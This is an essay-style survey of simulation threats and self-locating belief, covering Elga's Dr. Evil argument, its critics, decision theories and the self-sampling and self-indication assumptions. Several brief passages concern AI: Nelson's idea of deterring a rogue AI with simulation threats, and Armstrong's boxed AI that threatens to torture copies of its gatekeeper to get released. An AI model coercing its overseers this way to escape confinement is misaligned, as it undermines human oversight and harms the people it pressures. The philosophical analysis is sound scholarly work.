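# Threats to simulate and harm copies of the person threatened

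## What is a simulation threat, and what does it need in order to work?

A simulation threat is a threat to create or run copies of someone, or other simulated people, and to harm them unless that person meets a demand. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have discussed such threats since the early 2000s, mostly as thought experiments. The threats are odd because the threatener appears to need so little. He can harm a copy somewhere else, without reaching the person he is threatening or controlling anything around them, and the person may still have a reason to give in.

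This small example has all the parts of a simulation threat. Mara guards a vault from a windowless room with a desk, a screen and a button that unlocks the vault door. A message appears on the screen. Its senders claim that overnight they made a copy of Mara, with her memories, and sat the copy at an identical desk in an identical room, where the copy is now reading the same message. The copy's button doesn't unlock anything, but the senders can see whether the copy presses it. The message ends, "Press the button within ten minutes, or we will hurt the copy."

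Mara is the *original*, the person whose behaviour the senders want to change. The *copy* is a duplicate whose experience Mara could not tell from her own. The copy might be biological or a program running on a computer. The threat has the same structure either way, as long as a program can have experiences.

### Concern and doubt

The message presses on Mara in two ways, and it is easy to run them together.

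Mara may not want the copy hurt. The copy is a person with Mara's childhood memories and fear of dentists, and Mara can feel for her as she would for a hostage. This is pressure through concern. It doesn't depend on any puzzle about personal identity, or even on copies. In the thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill a vast number of people, who need not resemble the person he is threatening.

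The other pressure, pressure through doubt, starts when Mara realises that the copy is reading the same words, has the same memories and is just as convinced that it is Mara. She can't tell from anything in the room which of the two she is. If she is the copy and doesn't press the button, she will feel the pain. So even a completely selfish Mara, who doesn't care how many copies suffer, has some reason to press it.

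Pressure through doubt, unlike pressure through concern, depends on self-locating uncertainty (not knowing which of several individuals, or which of several moments, one is). Suppose the senders paint the door of the copy's room red, leave Mara's door blue, and tell both women so. Mara sees a blue door and no longer doubts that she is the original. Her concern for the copy is unchanged, and if it was strong enough to make her press before, it still is. The copy sees a red door and knows that she is the one facing the threatened harm. She presses at once, but this doesn't help the senders, because her button unlocks nothing.

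Exploiting Mara's concern for the copy and exploiting her doubt about whether she is the copy require slightly different threats. "Press the button, or we hurt the copy" doesn't specify whose press counts. If the senders want to exploit her concern, Mara's press should count, because otherwise she can't spare the copy by pressing. If they want to exploit her doubt, the harm should depend on the copy's choice. A woman who suspects that she is the copy, and knows that only Mara's press counts, can see that pressing won't protect her.

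### Where the idea comes from

The main versions appeared between 2002 and 2010. The philosopher Adam Elga (2002), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a preprint published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2004, imagined a villain whose enemies tell him that they have duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using such a threat to deter a rogue AI. That December, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted that Elga had described a similar approach with humans in place of AIs. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's mugging* appeared on 19 October 2007. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described a boxed AI, confined to a computer with only a text channel, that threatens to torture millions of copies of its gatekeeper and then asks him how certain he is that he is outside the box.

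### What doubt needs before it can move anyone

Pressure through concern, when it works, works much as hostage-taking does. Pressure through doubt requires more. According to Elga, what his villain ought to do depends on what the villain ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values together ought to guide his action. For Mara, this means four conditions. She has to give real credence (degree of belief) to being the copy. The harm has to affect something she cares about. Her way of making decisions has to lead her from that belief and that preference to pressing the button. And she has to believe that the senders are able and willing to carry out the threat.

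This belief is unusual because a person can know everything else about the world and still lack it. Elga illustrates this with O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows beforehand that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking, so the two will feel exactly alike. When he wakes at one, he knows the whole history of the night but not what time it is. Philosophers describe his position with *centered worlds*. A centered world is a complete way for the world to be, plus a marked individual and a marked time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. O'Leary has the map but is unsure where to put the arrow. Mara is in the same position if she believes the message. She knows that there are two women in two rooms and that only one button matters, but not which woman she is. Her memories of a life as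 Mara do not obviously help, because the copy has them too.

Some minds might never get as far as doubt. Nelson, thinking about which AIs such a threat could deter, listed several ways for a target to be immune. Its makers, believing their own world to be real, might program in an axiom that the AI's world is not a simulation. An evolutionary process might produce the same axiom because it was useful. The AI's reasoning might depart from ideal probabilistic reasoning in just the way that makes it reject the possibility. Or it might destroy the world before it got around to considering the question. (That last one is a useful reminder that a threat has to get a hearing.)

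Nelson assumed that humans are already immune to simulation threats. He conceded that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this reasoning if someone tried it on them. He also guessed that Elga, who concludes that the villain ought to surrender, would not surrender himself, though he admitted that the guess was unfalsifiable. The guess is weak evidence, but it illustrates a case the condition has to exclude, since a person can grant in a seminar that she might be a copy and still give the thought no weight when the threat arrives.

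Suppose Mara does give it weight. Whether the threat works then depends on what she wants. If she wants to avoid pain, it gives her a reason to comply. But suppose she cares only about keeping the vault shut, not about what happens to her. Pressing her button opens the vault if she is the original and has no effect on it if she is the copy. By her standards, refusing is never worse and is better if she is the original, so she refuses even if she is 99% sure that she is the copy. An AI could have preferences like these, and Nelson's list includes one whose goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Elga's villain is easier to sway because he reasons that his evil plans are not worth the risk of torture. That premise is about his values, so a fanatic with the same beliefs could reject it.

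### Three ways of choosing

A person needs a rule for getting from beliefs and preferences to an act, and three theories of rational choice matter here. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), one chooses the act that causes the best outcome. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about what people like oneself are doing. Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), one follows the policy that would have looked best before learning one's situation.

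The three usually agree, but they disagree in cases like this one. Ida and Ruth are twins who share a summer cottage that needs cleaning before the season. Each can give up one Saturday to clean it, on different weekends, and there is enough work for both. Each sister values a day's cleaning, whoever does it, at two thirds of a Saturday. They think alike and nearly always make the same choices, but they have not discussed this one, and Ida is at home deciding whether to go.

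If Ida follows CDT, she stays home. Her going would not affect what Ruth does, and she would give up a whole Saturday for a benefit worth two thirds of one. If she follows EDT, she goes, because her going would be strong evidence that Ruth goes too, and two cleanings are worth more to her than the Saturday she would give up.

Suppose a neighbour phones Ida to say that Ruth cleaned last week. An evidential Ida now stays home, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about Ruth. An updateless Ida still goes, because she follows the rule she would have wanted before the call, when she was just as likely to be the sister who went first. If both sisters clean regardless of what they hear, each gets two cleanings for one Saturday of work. If whichever sister hears of the other's work stays home, one sister does the only cleaning. Cleaning regardless is therefore the better rule on average.

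Mara can reason in any of these ways. A causal Mara asks what pressing her own button will cause, whichever room she is in. An evidential Mara adds that if she presses, the other woman very probably presses too, which can matter to her even when the senders have tied the harm to the original's button alone. An updateless Mara asks what rule for answering such messages would have been best before any message came, and she can also consider how the rule affects anyone's reasons for sending one. Nelson considered a cruder possibility, an AI with a built-in goal of not letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even when giving in would serve its other goals. A target with that goal could accept that it may be a copy, dislike the prospect of being harmed, and still refuse.

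### Believing the threatener

Elga meets the remaining condition by stipulating that his villain knows the senders never issue false or misleading messages. Nelson had to list it as a requirement of his scheme: the AI must come to think that it may be living in a simulated environment, that a powerful friend of the humans controls the simulation, and that this friend will reward it for being nice to them and punish it for being mean.

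The senders' ability and willingness to carry out the threat affect different parts of Mara's reasoning. If she doubts that anyone can copy a person, she has less reason to think she might be a copy. If she is certain that the copy exists but suspects that the senders would not really hurt anyone, she remains just as unsure whether she is the copy, but she should expect less harm if she is. Someone who doubts the senders' technology and someone who doubts their resolve may both refuse, but evidence that would change one person's mind might not change the other's.

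### Four quantities

Let *N* be the number of copies, which is 1 in Mara's case. Let *t* be the prior probability that the threat is real, meaning the probability Mara assigns before considering what she might infer from her own existence about the number of copies. Let *H* be the harm to each copy that refuses, and *C* the original's loss if she complies, both measured on the same scale.

Take concern first. Suppose that Mara minds a copy's pain as much as her own, and that the senders will hurt all the copies if she refuses. She expects refusal to do harm of *t* × *N* × *H*, and so she presses when

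*t* × *N* × *H* > *C*.

For doubt, one more letter is useful. Let *q* be Mara's credence that she is herself a copy facing a real threat, and assume that she is selfish, follows CDT and knows that the senders will punish each copy for its own refusal. Refusing costs her *H* if she is a copy and nothing if she is not. Pressing costs her *C* if she is the original and nothing if she is a copy. She presses when

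*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or in other words when *q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the torture would be a thousand times as bad for her as the loss of the vault, the threshold is 1/1001, just under a tenth of one percent. The threat can therefore work even if Mara thinks she is probably not a copy, as long as she cannot justify a probability below about one in a thousand that she is. A threatener who can make *H* larger can lower the threshold further.

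The number of copies, *N*, affects the two formulas differently. Under concern, *N* multiplies the harm, so if *t* stays fixed, doubling the number of copies doubles the pressure, without limit. Under doubt, *N* matters only through *q*, which can't exceed 1. A million copies might make Mara nearly certain that she is one of them, but she can suffer only one copy's share of the pain. The prior *t* also affects *q*, because there are no copies if the senders are lying. Philosophers disagree about how *N* and *t* should combine.

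The value of *q* is open to dispute even in the simplest case, where Mara is sure the senders are telling the truth and there is exactly one copy. One half seems natural, but someone could argue that she is entitled to keep trusting her memory of walking to work this morning and sitting down at her desk, and so to keep *q* close to zero.

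## After a copy of you is made, how sure should you be that you are the original?

Elga argues that if there is one copy, and neither of you can tell from your own experience which one you are, you should be exactly 50% confident that you are the original. On his view, your memories of a life as the original don't justify any more confidence. He argued for this with a story about a villain.

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The letter says that the Force has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its lab. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both men are now reading the letter. The Force will treat Dup well if he goes through the motions of shutting down the battlestation and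 surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies or misleads.

Elga describes two ways for Dr. Evil to reason. In the first, he notices that he and his duplicate, Dup, are in the same state of mind, and concludes that he ought to be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and holds out, he faces torture, and his plans are not worth that risk, so he should surrender. In the second, which he could have worked out before any letter came, he is sure that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can breach his station. He doesn't care what happens to any duplicates the Force makes. However many there are, he should stay certain that he is Dr. Evil, and the duplicate should be equally certain, though it will be wrong.

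Elga holds that only the first line is correct and that Dr. Evil ought to surrender. The second line has some appeal, because a minute ago Dr. Evil knew who he was, and since then he has only read a letter. The usual Bayesian rule for learning, *conditionalization*, also seems to support him, because anyone who follows it stays certain of what he was already certain of, whatever else he learns. But the rule fails for ordinary beliefs about where or when one is. A professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon could never, by following it, come to believe that noon had arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs amending or supplementing for such beliefs, but they disagree about how. So Dr. Evil can't defend his certainty just by pointing out that he had it before.

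### Which positions deserve equal credence

Elga calls two centered worlds, the maps with a "you are here" arrow, *similar* if they belong to the same possible world, so that they differ at most in where the arrow points, and if the individuals they mark are in states that feel exactly alike, including apparent memories. His indifference principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence.

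Because of the first condition, the principle doesn't imply that you are probably a brain in a vat. A brain in a vat in another possible world might have experiences that match yours at this moment. You couldn't tell its predicament from yours by introspection, but you may think its world is far less likely to be the real one. Elga considers a stronger principle that would assign equal credence to all indistinguishable predicaments, even those in different possible worlds, and dismisses it as absurd.

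Elga allows a default bias against the hypothesis that the world is nothing like what you believe, but not against the hypothesis that you are somewhere else in the world you believe in. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that some of these brains are in states just like his own, he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is. Dr. Evil's doubt is of the same kind, because the hypothesis that he is Dup fits everything he believes about what exists and what has happened.

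### Why memory doesn't settle it

Both men remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, but Elga argues that neither should conclude from this memory that he is the original. He compares them to O'Leary, the man in the car trunk, who wakes at one and remembers no earlier waking. Elga argues that O'Leary should not conclude from this that it is one o'clock.

Elga grants that people should normally trust their memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you should believe that nobody did. But if you are sure that you would already have forgotten being tickled, the lack of a memory is no evidence either way. O'Leary has a similar reason to distrust his memories. At nine in the evening, just after someone locked him in, he believed that his state of mind occurred only once in all of history. When he wakes at one, he believes that his present state occurs twice,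 and that in one of those occurrences its memories mislead. Dr. Evil comes to believe the same about his own state when he reads the letter.

Dr. Evil may keep some of his trust in his memories. Elga assumes that the Force can duplicate people but can't invent memories from nothing, so Dr. Evil can rely on his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil. But he can't assume that it happened to him. Someone with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear is in much the same position, confident that somebody else held the bear.

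The argument so far supports some uncertainty about whether you are the original, but you could be 95% sure or 50% sure and still be uncertain. Elga needs another argument to get the exact figure.

### Al, his duplicate and a biased coin

In Elga's case *Duplication*, a man named Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will make a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment overnight. In the morning, the two wake in indistinguishable states. How confident should Al now be that he is Al?

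Elga adds a coin toss that makes no difference to the copying. In *Toss and Duplication* the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and then duplicate Al however it lands. Because the toss is irrelevant to the copying, Al's confidence that he is Al should be the same as in the simpler case. But he could now be in any of four positions (heads and Al, heads and the duplicate, tails and Al, tails and the duplicate), and Elga makes three claims about how he should divide his credence among them:

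1. Al's credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should be 10%.

The first claim follows from the known chance of heads, since Al has learned nothing about how the coin landed. The second holds because the copying is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Al would learn nothing about the coin by finding out who he is. The third is the disputed one, but if all three are true, the numbers follow.

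The second claim implies that tails-and-Al is nine times as probable as heads-and-Al, and the third implies the same of tails-and-duplicate. The two tails positions are therefore equally probable, and since the first claim gives tails a total probability of 0.90, each gets 0.45. Heads-and-Al gets a ninth of 0.45, which is 0.05, and heads-and-duplicate gets the remaining 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

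The argument doesn't work without the third claim, because a man can satisfy the first two whether he is 90% or 99.99% sure that he is Al.

Elga defends the third claim with another case, *Coma*. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes therefore knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. This is exactly the information in the third claim, so Elga needs to show only that the person who wakes should have a credence of 10% in heads. He argues that Al was sure before he slept that the chance of heads was 10%, and that on waking he has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss.

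For readers who doubt that a credence in *Coma* carries over to a conditional credence in *Toss and Duplication*, Elga adds a version in which both men wake and the researchers put one of them into the coma five minutes later. Whoever is still awake after five minutes has learned the same fact as someone who wakes in *Coma*. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and then to zero, and sees no point at which the right credence would change.

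The memory objection can be raised again here. Al remembers being Al as a child, so perhaps he should trust the memory, conclude that he is Al, and infer that the coin landed heads. Elga replies by imagining the evening before, when Al can't sleep because he knows there is a 90% chance that the coin will land tails and he will go into a coma. If the objection is right, whoever wakes should announce with relief, "I made it!" Al can even see in advance that the waker will be entitled to say this however the coin lands. Elga thinks this is plainly wrong, since Al was always sure that someone would wake in just this state.

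The argument extends beyond a single copy and a single question. If Al is unsure about many other things, one can pick any two similar positions, suppose that he is in one or the other, and run the coin argument on those two alone. With *N* copies that certainly exist, each of the *N* + 1 positions gets the same share. (How to count when the copies may not exist at all is a separate dispute, between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.)

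### Do the original and the copy have the same evidence?

Elga assumes that two people whose experiences feel alike have the same evidence. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, pointed out that some philosophers, called *externalists*, deny this. They hold that a person's experiences or evidence depend partly on the person's surroundings. On one externalist view of experience, two prisoners who look at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences because each sees a different cup. If that view is right, Dr. Evil and Dup are never in similar positions. The indifference principle could still be true, but it would have no cases to apply to.

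Externalism about evidence is a more serious problem for Elga's argument. If a person's evidence consists of what he knows, as Timothy Williamson argues, Dr. Evil's evidence may include the fact that he is on the moon. Dup can't know that he is on the moon, because he isn't there. Dr. Evil would then have evidence that he isn't Dup, even though Dup feels just as sure.

Weatherson doesn't regard this as a refutation, because Elga surely rejects both views and raising them without argument would beg the question. Externalism also has a practical drawback for someone facing a threat, since the man who lacks the evidence can't tell that he lacks it. Still, an externalist doesn't have to accept that, after reading the letter, Dr. Evil should assign a probability of one half to being the original.

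### A thousand rooms and an infinity of Morgans

Two of Weatherson's other objections concern cases with many copies. In one, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of Dakota, an epistemology student, and puts the thousand Dakotas in a ring of cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Nobody can see a difference between neighbouring cells, so each Dakota should give equal credence to being in any cell and in the one next to it. Repeating this reasoning around the ring, even a Dakota who can see that her walls are green should think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one.

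The problem is that two positions can each be indistinguishable from a third but distinguishable from each other, whereas two positions that each deserve the same credence as a third must deserve the same credence as each other. Weatherson offers Elga two replies and considers both defensible. Elga could deny that neighbouring shades are indistinguishable, or he could call two positions similar only if exactly the same positions are indistinguishable from each of them, a test that neighbouring cells fail. Neither reply affects the case of Dr. Evil, in which the two battlestations match perfectly.

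Weatherson also found a gap in the wording of Elga's principle. Leslie is locked in a car trunk like O'Leary, and she has discovered an element but knows only that its half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. She gives credence zero to each of the uncountably many possible values. A centered world specifies everything, including the half-life, so every centered world also gets credence zero, and she satisfies the principle whatever she thinks about the time. Weatherson's repair is to compare "first waking" and "second waking" directly. He thinks Elga should accept it, because otherwise Dr. Evil could escape the threat by hearing about a new element.

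The infinite case poses a more serious problem. Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on each one's left leg in ink that she can't see. She should have the same credence in having each number. That credence must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than one. But she is certain that she has some number. Her credences therefore violate *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that at least one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

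Some distinguished probabilists, including Bruno de Finetti, have been willing to give up the rule. Weatherson shows a problem with doing so. Morgan also has an invisible number on her right leg, which counts how often Dr. Evil has wiped her memory and could also be anything. If she supposes that the left number is 57, she should be certain that the right number is larger, because only 58 of its possible values are no larger than 57 and infinitely many are larger. The same goes for any left number. But if she supposes instead that the right number is 68, she should be certain that the left number is at least as large, and the same goes for any right number. So she can't conclude that a claim is improbable just because it would be improbable whatever the number on her left leg was, even though that reasoning looks harmless.

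Restricting the principle to finite numbers of copies doesn't fully solve this. In Weatherson's last case, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him on a six. On any other roll he will release Odysseus for now, make two duplicates, tell them both the same story and roll again for them, doubling the group each round until a six comes up. Having heard the story, Odysseus faces a roll with a one in six chance of torture. But if the process stops at the first roll, there is one Odysseus and Dr. Evil tortures him. If it stops at the second, there are three and he tortures two, and if it stops at the third, there are seven and he tortures four. Whenever the process stops, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of them, so by indifference Odysseus should put his danger above one half. The two answers conflict even though the number of copies is infinite only if no six ever comes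 up, which has probability zero.

These cases are good evidence that the indifference principle can't hold in every case if everything else people believe about probability is true. Weatherson calls the infinite argument persuasive but admits that he can't make it conclusive. The argument also doesn't seem to help Dr. Evil, who faces one duplicate and no unbounded process.

### Risk and uncertainty

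Weatherson's main objection, which does apply to Dr. Evil, is that Elga turns ignorance about who one is into a precise probability without enough justification. The objection rests on a distinction between *risky* and *uncertain* matters that comes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Where a roulette ball will land is risky, because the player doesn't know the answer but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether someone will attack an American city with nuclear weapons this century is uncertain, because nobody knows and nobody has good reason to name a precise probability. In Weatherson's view, people start out with uncertainty, and being able to treat something as a risk is an achievement.

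Weatherson would represent Dr. Evil's opinion by a set of probability functions. The functions all give the same probability to a risky claim, but their probabilities for an uncertain claim spread over a range, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. The range for "I am Dr. Evil" can be the same as the range for "I am Dup", which keeps the intuition that the two men's positions are on a par. Both might run from 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.2 to 0.8. Dr. Evil then treats the two hypotheses alike without giving either a credence of one half.

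Weatherson doesn't think *Coma* shows that your credence that you are the original must be a precise number. He thinks Elga is wrong to say that Al wakes with no information relevant to the toss. Al sees colours, feels aches and has stray thoughts, and he doesn't know that these are unrelated to whether he is Al. He may also not know whether externalism about evidence is true, and so may not know whether his credence in heads should change. More fundamentally, having no reason to raise or lower a credence is different from having a reason to keep it the same.

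Weatherson supports this with an example about a horse race. Mack bets on one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this, so her credence that the die landed on two is one sixth, but she knows nothing about the horses. Then she learns that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, Al wakes in *Coma* and learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his credence that he is Al ranged from 40% to 60% when both men were awake, his credence in heads now ranges from about 7% to about 14%.

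This is a good reply to *Coma*, because it explains how someone can stop being guided by a known chance without learning anything that favours either outcome. But it doesn't restore Dr. Evil's certainty. Darren Bradley sided with Elga and defended the principle against Weatherson in a chapter of *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs* (2007).

### The charge of circularity

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), the philosopher Feraz Azhar and the physicists Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo challenge the same step without using ranges. They argue that Al has both lost and gained relevant information by the time he wakes in *Coma*. He is no longer certain that he is Al, but he now knows that learning either who he is or how the coin landed would tell him the other. So what he should think about the coin depends on how likely he already thought he was to be Al, which is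 the question *Coma* was supposed to answer.

The table compares a man who follows the indifference principle with one who is 90% sure he is Al when he wakes in *Toss and Duplication*. Both men satisfy Elga's first two claims.

| Position | Indifferent | 90% sure he is Al |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Al | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Heads, duplicate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tails, Al | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Tails, duplicate | 0.45 | 0.09 |
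| Credence in heads on waking in *Coma* | 10% | 50% |

Only the first and fourth positions are possible for someone who wakes in *Coma*. The indifferent man compares 0.05 with 0.45 and stays at 10%. The other compares 0.09 with 0.09 and goes to 50%. Azhar and colleagues put this in a formula. If *a* is the credence that he is Al, *d* the credence that he is the duplicate, and the coin has a 10% chance of heads, the credence in heads on waking is 10% multiplied by

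*F* = *a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*d*).

*F* equals 1, and the credence stays at 10%, only when *a* and *d* are both one half. They replace Elga's third claim with this formula and repeat his derivation. Al's credence that he is Al then comes out as whatever he assumed at the start. They conclude that he can assume any starting credence without inconsistency.

They still think indifference is a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either identity, and they plan to use it in their own work on cosmology, but they dispute that Elga has proved it. This matters because others have relied on the proof. The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher of physics Charles Sebens, who use the principle in interpreting quantum mechanics, had praised Elga for deriving it rather than simply postulating it. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise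 treats the principle as resting on plausibility assumptions, which the laws of probability can't supply.

Elga replied by email that the argument is no longer circular if one accepts the third claim as an undefended premise that is appealing in itself. Azhar and colleagues agree, but they don't find the claim appealing. Both sides accept that intelligent people can differ about it. It seems right to leave the dispute there, which makes the restless night before *Coma* more important than the algebra, because someone who finds it absurd for the waker to say "I made it!" has a reason to accept the third claim that doesn't come from liking indifference.

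### Could there be no right answer?

A person who rejects indifference but wants a definite number can adopt a bias towards being the ordinary, original sort of person. One motive comes from some cosmological theories, on which the universe contains huge numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance out of random motion and last only a moment. Some of them would be having exactly your present experiences, and since they are in your own world, indifference could commit you to thinking you are probably one of them. The draft paper *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) finds that bias has attractions as an answer to this scepticism but leads to puzzles, including about how credences should follow known chances. For example, if Al has a 90% bias towards being Al, he wakes in *Coma* 50% confident in heads, although he knows the coin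 had a 10% chance of landing that way.

Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no way of dividing one's credence among such positions is rationally required. When you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a process in your body determined when you woke, and you can base a good guess on what you know about that process. In Dr. Evil's case, there is a man on the moon and a man in the lab, but no process placed "him" in one of them, so nothing physical could make one division of credence correct. Adlam also asks why each conscious person should count as one unit. If several copies had very different masses, one could just as well spread credence equally over mass, which would give the heavier copies more.

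She rejects the third claim on similar grounds. If someone learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his only remaining question is the ordinary one of how the coin landed, and he should be 10% confident that it landed heads. But this doesn't settle what he should think when he has been told nothing, which is a physically different situation.

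Builes argues the opposite in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (*Noûs*, 2024). The usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another, such as simplicity, can't favour "I am Dr. Evil" over "I am Dup", since both describe the same world. And if Dr. Evil leans towards thinking he is Dr. Evil, Dup will lean the same way on the same evidence, so the two will disagree about who is who. Adlam replies that if there can be no reasons either way, any credence is permitted, not only an equal one, and that the disagreement shows a mistake only if there is a uniquely right answer. The second reply is fair. The first is less convincing for someone who has to act within ten minutes, because Dr. Evil will behave as if he had some credence, and it is odd to think he may choose any number for the probability that he is about to be tortured.

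### Should Dr. Evil surrender?

Suppose Dr. Evil is a selfish causal reasoner and torture would be a thousand times as bad for him as giving up his plans. Then, like Mara, he should comply if his credence that he is the copy is above about one in a thousand.

Dr. Evil should surrender if he accepts Elga's probability of one half and the torture would be worse than the loss. (Elga admits some discomfort with this conclusion, since Dr. Evil could prepare for the letter by making brains of his own.) Azhar and colleagues also say that he should surrender, on the same assumption about what he fears. But their mathematics doesn't require this, because a Dr. Evil who starts out 99.99% sure that he is the original is below the threshold for surrendering and can refuse without inconsistency.

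A moderate bias toward thinking he is the original isn't enough for Dr. Evil to hold out. In a footnote, Elga mentions an intermediate view, which he credits to James Pryor. On this view, memory keeps some of its force, and Al's credence in heads in *Coma* should be slightly above 10%. If it were 12%, Al would be about 55% sure that he was Al. With the same confidence, Dr. Evil would still think it 45% likely that he was facing torture. To hold out, he needs to be more than 99.9% sure that he is the original. Someone that biased would wake in *Coma* about 99% sure that a coin with a 10% chance of heads had landed heads.

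An externalist can justify refusing more simply, because the real Dr. Evil's evidence may rule out his being Dup. This justification is weaker if he has doubts about externalism. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to externalism being false and Elga being right. Averaging over the two theories then gives him half a percent of credence in being Dup, which is above the threshold. A firm externalist would answer that a man who knows where he is has no reason to average. On Adlam's view, it is rational for him either to surrender or to refuse.

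Weatherson's Dr. Evil has only a range of credences, so he needs a rule for acting on a range. If his credence in being Dup runs from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0.2 to 0.8, the rule hardly matters, because every number in the range is far above one in a thousand and surrender is the better choice at each. If the range runs from 0 to 1, surrender is better at some numbers and refusal at others. He may then do either under a permissive rule, which accepts any act that is best at some number in the range. Under a cautious rule, which compares the worst outcome of each act, he surrenders, since torture is worse than losing the battlestation.

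So on the permissive rule, Dr. Evil's being less than certain that he is the original isn't enough to make refusal irrational. His range of probabilities for being a copy must also stop short of zero. If its lowest value is one in a million, the Force can in principle make refusal irrational by threatening something more than a million times as bad as surrender. If the range goes all the way down to zero, no threat is bad enough to do so.

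## Does a larger number of copies make it more likely that you are one?

Dr. Evil can take it for granted that his duplicate exists, but Mara's only evidence of copies is a message on a screen, which may be a bluff. Elga's indifference principle doesn't determine how likely a bluff is, because it applies only to situations within the same possible world, and the bluff and the real threat belong to different worlds.

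Suppose Mara thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that the senders have done what they say, and suppose they claim to have made a million copies of her instead of one. If they are telling the truth, a million and one women are reading the message, rather than just one. Perhaps the fact that Mara is reading it is therefore evidence that there are many readers. Or perhaps she should ignore the number of copies, since a liar can type any number. Each view reflects a general assumption about what you can infer from your own existence.

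### Prisoners, beards and a coin

The names of both assumptions come from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which rejects one and defends the other, the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist, or from some *reference class* of them. His simplest example is a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, each in a separate cell. Ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten red. Each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If the prisoners all shared any other credence, an outsider could arrange bets that guaranteed the group a loss. This holds even if nobody shuffled the prisoners and they have been in their cells since birth.

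The dungeon always holds a hundred people, but in Bostrom's *Incubator* the number of people depends on a coin toss. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails, it makes one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads, it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and you find yourself in one of them, knowing all this. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

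Under SSA, your credence in tails should be one half, because somebody exists however the coin lands, and a second man on heads doesn't make heads any more likely. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Heads is then twice as likely as tails, so your credence in tails should be one third. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black, which was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads. This doubles the odds of tails, raising your credence in tails from one half to two thirds under SSA, and from one third to one half under SIA.

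Mara's situation is like that of someone in the dark room. If the threat is a bluff, there is only one Mara, just as the room has one occupant when the coin lands tails. If the threat is real, there are also *N* copies of her, just as the room has *N* extra occupants when the coin lands heads.

### The two formulas

Start with SSA, and let the reference class be everyone who is now in Mara's state of mind. That class has at least one member whether or not the senders are bluffing, so Mara learns nothing about its size from being in it. Her credence that the threat is real stays at *t*. If it is real, she is one of *N* + 1 readers, and by indifference her chance of being a copy is *N* / (*N* + 1). Her overall credence that she is a copy is therefore

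*q* = *tN* / (*N* + 1).

However large *N* gets, this never exceeds *t*.

Under SIA she weights each possibility by the number of readers in it. The real threat gets *t* × (*N* + 1) and the bluff gets (1 − *t*) × 1, which add up to 1 + *tN*. The copies account for *tN* of that total, so

*q* = *tN* / (1 + *tN*).

This approaches 1 as *N* grows. With *t* at one in ten thousand, the two formulas give these credences:

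| Number of copies claimed | Credence in being a copy, SSA | Credence in being a copy, SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

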